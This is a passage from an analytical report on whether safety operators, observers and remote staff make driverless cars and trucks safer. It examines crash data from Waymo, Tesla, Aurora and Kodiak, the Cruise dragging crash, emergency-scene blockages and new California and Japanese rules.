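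4. If the two still touched, they estimated how badly anyone would have been hurt from the speed and angle of impact.

More than 99.9 per cent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 27 cases, the simulation predicted a contact that the operator's takeover had avoided. The cars also had 20 real contacts, one of them during a separate 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. Two of the real contacts happened after the operator had taken over, and in simulation both had moderately worse outcomes without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated events, so they published totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

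The cars had 19 contacts with operators on board and would have had 46 without them. The operators prevented almost three in five of those 46, or one for every 226,000 miles. Most were minor, and no contact, real or simulated, was likely to cause a severe injury. But the operators prevented or softened five collisions that would have been hard enough to set off an airbag. Two collisions that hard still happened.

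Operators were much better at preventing some crashes than others. Fourteen of 15 angled collisions, which happen when vehicles cross or turn at junctions, occurred only in simulation, compared with two of 16 rear-end collisions. An operator can brake for a lorry that runs a stop sign, but can do little about a driver who hits the car while it waits at a red light. In another simulated crash, a driver was going the wrong way down the road late at night. Waymo's car would have stopped in its lane and been hit at 29 mph.

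These are estimates from a proprietary simulator. In the wrong-way case, the researchers assumed that the other driver was too drunk or tired to swerve. If that was wrong, the estimate overstates how useful the operator was. Conversely, an event simulated as a near miss could have been a crash if the other driver had been looking at a phone. Waymo checked parts of the simulator, such as how hard cars brake, against real cars on closed courses, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

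Waymo's operators were also unusually good. The company chose people with good driving records, taught them defensive driving, enforced strict rules on phone use and continually checked them for drowsiness. Uber's operators in Tempe had far less supervision, so Waymo's result applies only to well-supervised operators working with a 2019 system.

### Waymo without operators

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, adjusted for the districts where its cars drive most. It reports that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

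Both studies counted crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off, so they allow a rough comparison across the seven years:

| Waymo's cars | Airbag crashes | Miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, with operators | 2 | 6.1 million | 0.33 |
| 2019, simulated without operators | 7 | 6.1 million | 1.15 |
| To June 2026, nobody driving | 79 | 271.3 million | 0.29 |

The 2019 rate is based on only two crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.04 and 1.2, and the first and last rows can't show which arrangement is safer. The later miles also include San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are busier than suburban Phoenix. But the driverless cars of 2026 clearly crash less often than the 2019 simulation predicted for cars without operators. Better software now seems to do most of what the operators used to do.

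The largest improvement was in angled collisions, where the operators had helped most. In the 2019 data, including the simulations, these collisions set off an airbag about 0.8 times per million miles. Waymo now reports 12 airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections in all its driverless miles, or 0.04 per million. The two categories don't match exactly, but they are close enough for the drop to be real.

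Front-to-rear collisions now account for 34 of the 79 airbag crashes. If most of these are still other drivers running into the back of a Waymo, as in 2019, an operator could prevent few of them. An operator might help in the smaller number of crashes that remain, but might also swerve into something, as one did in Mountain View.

Waymo compiled these figures itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can check the figures. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where an operator could probably have steered around many of the construction zones that Waymo's cars entered. Crash rates also exclude cases where cars block a street without hitting anything, as happened in San Francisco.

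### Tesla's monitors in Austin

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. Jacobs (2026) writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. According to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, the monitor kept a finger on a switch that could stop the car.

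CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA by mid-February, two of which caused minor injuries. Fortune (2026) cited Electrek's estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 paid miles.

Electrek and others exaggerated the gap when they concluded that Tesla's robotaxis have a far worse crash rate than human drivers. Companies must report even a scraped bumper to NHTSA, while most figures for human drivers count only crashes that reached the police. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph across all 43 reports on Tesla's robotaxis up to September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

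Nobody outside Tesla can say how many crashes the monitors prevented. Electrek pointed out in late 2025 that Tesla had published no data on this. Until the spring of 2026, Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold the written description of each crash as confidential business information, so readers could not tell whether a monitor had pressed the switch late, early or not at all.

The released descriptions include two crashes in which a remote operator was driving with a monitor on board. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help because the car would not move on. A remote operator took control, sped up, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's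 robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, which conflicts with descriptions of monitors in the passenger seat. Someone on board with a steering wheel and permission to use it could probably have moved either car without hitting anything.

### Tesla after the monitors left

Tesla began removing its monitors on 22 January 2026. In July it told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That claim depends on what Tesla counts as "notable", because it had reported six crashes of driverless cars in May and June alone.

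That count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of Tesla. The NHTSA reports it used include 19 crashes with a monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, so they crashed about once every 83,000 miles. Cars with monitors crashed once every 57,000 miles up to February.

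This does not show that the monitors made things worse. If the true rates were the same, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 28 per cent of the time. Tesla had also updated the software over the months in between, and it presumably removed monitors first where it trusted the cars most. The earlier mileage figure, unlike the later one, covers only paid miles.

On these estimates, the driverless cars' crash rate roughly halved after July. They had nine crashes in perhaps 450,000 miles up to the end of July, and 15 in about 1.5 million miles over the next two months. Motorhead stresses the surge in the number of crashes, from three a month to nine in August and six in September.

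Tesla's safety report covers 3.1 million miles driven without staff on board up to 18 October, and counts nobody injured by a robotaxi. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that the count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. The count leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Excluding that crash is reasonable for judging how the robotaxi drove, and a monitor could not have prevented it either. But the exclusion means Tesla's figure cannot be compared with Waymo's injury figures, which count crashes regardless of who caused them.

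Remote operators still sometimes drive Tesla's cars when there is no monitor on board. They were in control during three of the 24 driverless crashes. In those three, the cars hit a tree stump, a dumpster and a parked SUV, the last two at about 1 mph or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over. Waymo, by contrast, told a US senator in February that its remote staff had never driven its cars in service.

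Reports of a crash can disagree about whether a safety monitor was on board. In August 2026, a new two-seat Tesla Cybercab drove into a large water-filled pothole in a car park. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) says a monitor was in the car, while UA.News lists the crash as driverless.

In late 2025 Electrek calculated that Tesla's cars crashed once every 62,500 miles with monitors, and Waymo's once every 98,600 miles without them. Electrek counted all of Waymo's reported crashes but only its driverless miles, which if anything overstates Waymo's crash rate. The comparison suggests that a monitor with a stop switch did not make up for Tesla's less mature system, but it doesn't show how much monitors help, because Tesla's cars might have crashed far more often without them.

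### Aurora's observers

Aurora launched driverless freight service in Texas in May 2025 with an observer in the back of the cab. Within weeks, the truck maker PACCAR asked Aurora to move the observer to the driver's seat while the trucks contained prototype parts, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix* (2026).

Aurora said the request was not due to a safety or technical problem. The observer was there to monitor the trip and help if the truck broke down. In *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026), a spokesperson said observers could sit anywhere because they "do not interact with the truck" while it drives itself.

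If that is accurate, Aurora's miles with an observer are fair evidence of how the truck drives alone, but poor evidence of how it copes with a breakdown alone, because somebody was there to help. It is also hard to believe that an employee within reach of a steering wheel would sit still while the truck headed for a barrier. Aurora could address both doubts by publishing how often observers touched the controls and how often they got out to do something. The second figure would be especially useful because hardly anyone has measured how much work people must do at the scene per million truck miles.

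In July 2026 Aurora launched trucks from a different manufacturer, International, with nobody in either front seat. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* reports that all of Aurora's earlier driverless trucks had carried an observer. An observer was therefore aboard for almost all of the nearly 440,000 driverless miles Aurora had recorded by the end of June. PACCAR and Volvo, its other truck-making partners, had still not fully approved running without an observer.

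A member of Aurora's roadside assistance team still rides in the rear of the new trucks on some trips, to gather feedback and help with breakdowns. Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving. It is also arranging for ordinary breakdown services to attend its trucks. Aurora seems to have decided that its trucks no longer need a person on board for the driving but sometimes still need one for breakdowns.

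A record of 440,000 miles is far too short to show how an observer affects serious crashes. American trucks are involved in roughly one or two deaths per 100 million miles, so an average human-driven fleet would probably also have had no deaths over that distance.

### Kodiak's observers

Kodiak also calls the people in its long-distance trucks observers, but they seem to be safety operators. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston route without an observer taking control, which implies that an observer could. Kodiak plans to remove the observer by the end of 2026. Kodiak says that a safety driver sits behind the wheel on its 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo.

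A run without a takeover is encouraging but weak evidence. If Kodiak completed 1,000 consecutive runs of about 240 miles between Dallas and Houston without the observer stepping in, the trucks might still need a person as often as once every 80,000 miles, by the rule of three. Waymo's operators prevented a contact once every 226,000 miles in 2019, so the 1,000 runs would not rule out that Kodiak's observers are needed nearly three times as often.

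Kodiak also publishes a readiness score, which was 96 per cent at the end of September, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*. The score measures how much of the company's safety case is materially complete, not the share of emergencies the truck can handle.

Kodiak's empty-cab trucks haul sand to oil and gas wells in Texas and New Mexico for Atlas Energy Solutions. Atlas had 28 of them in March, and they logged more than 23,500 driverless hours in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Trucker's *Truckers may soon share highways with 100 driverless rigs*. They run on private industrial roads, and Atlas doesn't expect to use them on public roads until 2027. If Kodiak's empty trucks crashed less often than its trucks with observers, the most likely reason would be that they meet far less traffic.

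### Isolating the operator's effect

Companies remove operators from the roads and vehicles where they expect the least trouble, and keep them on new routes and with new software. In every fleet, operators therefore tend to ride in the vehicles most likely to crash. A simple comparison of crash rates with and without operators will make them look useless or even harmful when they are preventing crashes, just as intensive care would look harmful because its patients die more often than those on ordinary wards.

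In the cleanest test, identical vehicles would run the same software on the same routes, and a new random selection of them would carry operators each day. The same crash-reporting rules would apply to both groups, and remote staff would have the same powers over each. But if operators halved Waymo's current rate of airbag crashes, a trial would need about 160 million miles with operators and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That total is more than all of Waymo's driverless driving up to June 2026. If operators prevented a quarter of the crashes, each group would need about 760 million miles for the same chance of detection.

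Hard braking is much more common than crashes that deploy an airbag, so a trial that counted hard braking would need far fewer miles. But an operator who brakes early and firmly for a hazard may raise the count while making the trip safer.

Repeating Waymo's 2019 study with current vehicles would be more practical. A company could put operators in a random sample of its fleet for a few months, then simulate what the software running at the time would have done if the operator had not taken over. Random selection matters because operators who ride only on the hardest routes will have more collisions to prevent. The company would also need to count the collisions that operators caused as well as those they prevented, and let outsiders examine the simulator.

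Kodiak could do something similar on the road between Dallas and Houston. If it kept the same software and hours of operation for a while before and after removing the observer, it could compare hard braking, unplanned stops and time spent stranded on the shoulder. This would take far fewer miles than comparing crashes, and the time stranded would show how long a truck waits for help when nobody is in the cab.

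## Emergencies met with nobody on board

When a driverless vehicle has an emergency, its software has to act first. Remote staff may join within seconds, but anyone needed to handle the vehicle or help an injured person must travel to it. The best-documented failure of this arrangement happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped on top of a woman and then pulled over with her still underneath.

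### The Cruise crash

The Cruise car had no passengers and was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

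*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened from reports that Cruise had commissioned. Philip Koopman is an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicles. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and the last column adds what an attentive operator with a full set of controls might have done.

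| Seconds | What happened | What an operator might have done |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the Cruise car's lane while the car speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph | Hold back until she was clear |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Slow down in case she turned back |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Brake |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | Too late to start reacting |
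| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel runs over her | Brake |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Keep it stopped |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph | Brake |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over | Brake |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good after about 20 feet | Call 911 and keep the car still |

The car could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. An operator would have had 2.1 seconds to brake by then, counting from the Nissan's collision with her, or 3.9 seconds counting from when she stopped in traffic. The average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' review was 2.72 seconds. An operator who reacted only to the collision would therefore probably have been too late, but one who grew wary when she stopped in traffic would have had time. Cruise's consultants accepted that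 at least some drivers would have braked or swerved. But the Nissan's driver, who had her directly ahead, braked only after hitting her.

An operator would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact and started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. Cruise's consultants conceded that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking. If an operator had braked 2.72 seconds after the impact, the car would have been moving again for less than a second and would probably have dragged the pedestrian a few feet instead of 20.

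That depends on the operator having a brake pedal. An operator with only a passenger's emergency stop lever might have instructed the car to do what it was already doing, because such a lever commands the automated system to pull over where it can.

Cruise's remote agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, were too late to stop the car. According to Fortune (2024), they received a three-second video of the collision only after the car had begun to pull over. The car stopped because it detected that a wheel was slipping, but it never recognised that someone was trapped. If it had not detected the slipping wheel, it might have gone up to 100 feet.

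In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that even without an operator on board, the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. Waiting would have had almost no downside. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed the car to move quickly because the public had heavily criticised the company for blocking traffic. A person on board could have got out and looked under the car, so Cruise would not have had to choose between blocking the road and moving without knowing what was there.

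Remote staff had seen the woman on the bonnet and heard the bumps, but Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called 911. A bystander's call reached dispatchers two minutes after the crash. Emergency crews were there by the eighth minute, and Cruise's field staff arrived between the tenth and the fifteenth. An operator on board could have saved most of the first two minutes by calling at once, but one of the car's tyres was resting on the woman's leg, and she would still have needed firefighters to free her.

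Cruise's incident team first classed the crash as minor. According to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026), the company then left the dragging out of its crash report, which led to the suspension of its permit, the chief executive's resignation and eventually General Motors' decision to shut Cruise down. The remote staff could have told their colleagues what they had seen, so the reporting failure had little to do with the lack of a driver on board.

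### A car that waited

A Waymo car did much better on 23 January 2026, when a nine-year-old ran out from between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Slowing that much takes about 0.7 seconds of hard braking. Even the forewarned truck drivers on Daimler's test track took longer than that to react, so a safety operator would almost certainly not have braked sooner.

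According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the collision and stayed there. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The child walked to the side of the road with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

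Koopman had recommended this order of events after the Cruise crash. But this case was also easier, because the child stood up and the agent had no reason to fear that anyone was under the car. If the child had been bleeding heavily, the agent could have made the same phone call but could not have pressed on the wound.

Waymo says its model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison seems to assume the human was also driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, since the crash happened beside a queue of cars outside a primary school, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

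### What remote staff can do

Most companies use remote assistance rather than remote driving. When a car's automated system cannot proceed or has low confidence in how to proceed, it requests help from a remote agent and then accepts or rejects the advice.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives the fullest account of these operations, based on answers from seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their agents help. Tesla said its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that Tesla allows this only after staff have tried everything else.

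According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars. That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars. Half the agents are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines. A separate US team of Waymo's most experienced agents handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. The agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to employ agents overseas.

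Markey's office worried about the delay on the connection. Companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 for its American agents and 250 for those overseas, while May Mobility, another robotaxi company, reported a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

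Delay in remote driving is more dangerous at higher speeds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, half a second passes between an event on the road and the agent's command reaching the vehicle, even if the agent reacts instantly. A car at 10 mph travels about 2.2 metres in that time, and a truck at 65 mph about 14.5 metres. The agent's reaction time adds much more. So remote driving may be adequate for moving a stuck robotaxi out of a junction, but nobody should rely on it to save a truck drifting out of its lane.

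For a car that has already stopped, the wait for an agent and the accuracy of the agent's answer matter far more than a quarter of a second. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

Remote assistance also works only if the automated system recognises that it needs help. Koopman told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" (republished in The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026). In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée entered a construction zone on a Californian highway. It swerved through the cones and accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane, past workers and police officers shouting at it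 to stop. Slade pressed the support button, but said nobody answered until the car had left the highway.

A safety operator would have been far more useful than remote staff in that case. An operator could have seen the closed lane and cones and braked at any point. Even untrained passengers understood that the car should stop, but they had no brake pedal.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

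San Francisco officials wrote in a presentation to regulators, City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), that nobody outside the companies knew how often driverless cars blocked streets, because operators did not disclose their unexpected stops. The city counted 92 incidents over seven months, largely from what people happened to report. The real number was probably much higher, because many of the stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice them.

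Responders have often had to move the cars themselves. On 30 August 2025 a grass fire closed Interstate 280 south of San Francisco, and officers escorted stranded drivers the wrong way back along the highway. Waymo's remote staff tried and failed to move a stranded Waymo. A highway patrol officer then had to take over from its automated system, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identified at least six cases in which responders took control of a Waymo during an emergency.

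The most widely reported case happened after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, on 1 March 2026. A Waymo that was trying to make a U-turn stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes what a police officer had to do:

1. The officer reached the car about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo.
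2. Gaining access to the car and climbing into the front seat took about another 30 seconds.
3. Switching off the automated system, with Waymo's help, and driving into a nearby car park took nearly a minute.

Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the local ambulance service told Axios that the delay had no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The procedure worked, but only because a trained officer was free to use it, and officers at a mass shooting have more urgent things to do. An operator on board could have finished the U-turn or backed out of the way in a few seconds, without any special skill.

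In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the industry's habit of calling such scenes rare "edge cases" and told companies to present their solutions by the end of the month. Although the letter went to every developer, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the obvious target.

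Morrison did not say how many incidents NHTSA had documented or compare them with miles driven. Waymo's fleet had grown from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000, so more incidents would be likely even if each car had improved. Waymo says its rate of unusual incidents is falling but has not published the data needed to check this. The rate matters less to fire chiefs, who need a clear street at every fire regardless of how many trips the cars have completed without trouble.

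Morrison wanted the automated systems to recognise emergency scenes and keep out of the way. The letter did not require a person on board. By August NHTSA had met several developers and was drafting guidance and performance standards for automated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers had to block it with their vehicles before it fell in behind them. An operator would have understood at once why the patrol cars were weaving across the lanes.

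Two weeks later, a Waymo was filmed crossing police tape at a crash investigation in Phoenix, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. Waymo said that an officer had strung the tape while the car was already there, that the tape had then fallen to the ground, and that the car had inched forward and stopped when the officer signalled. After the officer called Waymo's support line, remote staff solved the problem without anyone having to get in, and the car backed up and left by another street.

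### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance depends on only a few vehicles needing help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

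With 829 simultaneous requests, each of Waymo's roughly 70 agents would have had about 12 cars to handle, even with no other work. At 30 seconds per request, the last cars would have waited six minutes. The requests did not all arrive at once, but the agents also had to look after the rest of the fleet, and some cars probably sent another request at the next junction.

The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so this is not the number of cars that froze, as some later accounts treat it. Waymo says that not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to a summary of a March hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA.

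City records show what this meant for emergency services. In SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency listed 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency warned that it could not always separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut itself. Three incidents affected the fire department directly:

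- Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get through.
- A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. At 5:55, city staff were still asking when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven minutes after the first unit reached the fire, a dispatcher called Waymo's hotline, and was still on hold ten minutes later.

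That last delay shows how a company's support can fail just when responders need it. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline that afternoon and evening, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Dispatchers were also taking about 40 per cent more 911 calls than on an average day, and waiting for Waymo kept them from other emergencies.

San Francisco's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told the March hearing that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars, Futurism reports. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company had relied on responders too much. They declined to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more remote staff.

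This is the best evidence for having a person in every vehicle, because 829 operators would not have had to queue for attention. Each could have driven through the dark junctions like any other motorist. Even a licensed observer with no duty to drive could have moved a stopped car out of an ambulance's way.

It would also be a very expensive way to prepare for a rare event. Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that fewer of them request confirmation. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they may do nothing in an earthquake that also damages roads and mobile networks.

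The city had months to prepare for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Waymo sent an employee to the city's emergency centre and had a team ready to move stuck cars by hand. Its cars still blocked junctions, and some drivers were stuck behind them for more than three hours, The Star reports. Several cars ran out of battery in the gridlock, and tow trucks could not get through the traffic to them for two hours. An operator on board could have parked a car before its battery died, which the crews on standby could not do once the streets had filled up.

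### Crews sent by road

The times that crews and others have taken to reach or clear stopped vehicles vary widely:

| Event | Who dealt with it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo in front of an ambulance, Austin | Police officer | Under 3 minutes |
| Cruise car in front of a fire engine, San Francisco | Cruise employee | Within 5 minutes |
| Cruise crash, San Francisco | Cruise field staff arrive | 10 to 15 minutes |
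| Waymo in front of an ambulance, power cut | Waymo field team requested | Ambulance 40 minutes late |
| Waymos with flat batteries, 4 July | Tow trucks | 2 hours |

A passenger described the second case in an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. Her robotaxi had pulled out around a double-parked car and stopped facing a fire engine. She called the company through the car's intercom, and an employee got in and moved the car within five minutes. That is about as fast as a road crew can hope to respond in a city, but it is still a long delay for a fire engine.

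People report the dramatic cases, so these are not a fair sample. Better figures should come from California's SB 1246, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From July 2028, companies must record how long their crews take to arrive, and the DMV must publish quarterly summaries for each company, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

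The law's main substitute for a person on board is the "local incident technician". A company must dispatch one immediately when it learns that a crash or breakdown has immobilised a vehicle, blocked traffic or emergency access, or created a hazard. It must also do so whenever an emergency official or a 911 centre asks. The technician must be able to work with responders and either drive the vehicle away or tow it.

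SB 1246 also addresses the failures that occurred during the power cut. Since July 2026, companies in California have had to answer responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official message. Under the new law, they must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once. If the whole fleet fails, they must tell local authorities where the vehicles are and send technicians to any vehicles that remote staff cannot recover.

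The law is weakest on response time. It requires immediate dispatch but, as The Legal 500 describes it, sets no deadline for arrival. Local penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle apply only when a vehicle blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. The car in Austin would have been well under that limit. The DMV could still act against a company's permit for a shorter blockage.

The requirement that remote drivers be in the United States may also fail to cover Waymo's agents in the Philippines, because they advise the cars but do not steer them.

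Japan has put a similar duty into its Road Traffic Act, which has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who can ride in the vehicle or monitor it from elsewhere. After a crash, a remote supervisor must immediately alert the fire service, which also runs Japan's ambulances, and send staff to the scene. Those staff must then make the road safe. A supervisor on board must help the injured, as an ordinary driver must.

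Unlike Florida and Georgia, Japan therefore treats a remote supervisor differently from a person on board. It expects direct help only from someone who is present. But its law doesn't require the company to have anyone present, so an injured person may still have to wait for an ambulance.

Other American rules mostly concern planning and communication. Texas now requires automated fleets to have licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked responders there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would hold companies accountable for responder hotlines and training, and require NHTSA to set minimum standards within two years. Congress is unlikely to act on the bill this session.

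### Trucks far from a depot

All of the arrival times above come from cities, where robotaxi companies have depots and staff nearby. A truck may break down more than a hundred miles from either. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* describes a hypothetical driverless truck with a failed tyre on an interstate at 2 a.m., and asks who will protect approaching traffic during the 45 minutes before a support vehicle arrives. Cab-mounted beacons now provide part of that protection. The 45-minute wait is an assumption, and an optimistic one for many routes.

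Dallas and Houston are about 240 miles apart. If a company keeps a crew at each end and trucks break down at random points along the way, the nearer crew is 60 miles away on average and 120 miles at worst. At 60 mph, the drive takes one hour on average and up to two, plus the time needed to set off and get through any traffic jam the truck has caused. A third crew halfway along would cut the average drive to half an hour.

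| Work at the scene | When it matters | What remote staff can do | What a crew an hour away can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control severe bleeding or open an airway | First few minutes | Call an ambulance; advise anyone near the truck | Nothing in time |
| Put out a small fire | First minute or two | Call the fire service | Nothing in time |
| Warn traffic | At once | Check that the beacons are on; send digital alerts | Add triangles before a bend or crest |
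| Tell responders about the load and how to shut the truck down | When they arrive | Explain by voice link, if it still works | Help with recovery |
| Repair or move the truck | Within an hour or two | Guide it, if it can still drive | Almost everything |

A road crew is therefore a good substitute for an operator in the last row but a poor one in the first two. For injuries and fires, passing motorists and the public emergency services take the operator's place. The Cruise crash happened in the middle of a large city, and responders took up to eight minutes to arrive. They may take much longer on a rural interstate.

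Companies could station crews closer together. To reach any point between Dallas and Houston within ten minutes at 60 mph, a company would need a two-person crew every 20 miles, or 24 people on duty at all times. Putting an operator in every truck would take fewer people only if the company had fewer than 24 trucks on the road at once, so roadside crews become cheaper as fleets grow. Several companies could also share the crews. But even a crew that arrived in ten minutes would usually be too late to clear a blocked airway or put out a fire while it was still small.

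FreightWaves also argues that a driver may prevent some breakdowns by hearing a tyre lose pressure or smelling an electrical fault before any sensor detects it. Truckers do notice such things, and an observer who never touches the controls could too. The article gives no figures for how often drivers notice faults before the truck's sensors would have, and automated trucks can carry more sensors than ordinary ones. Still, smelling a smouldering brake ten minutes earlier may do more good than using an extinguisher after the fire has started.
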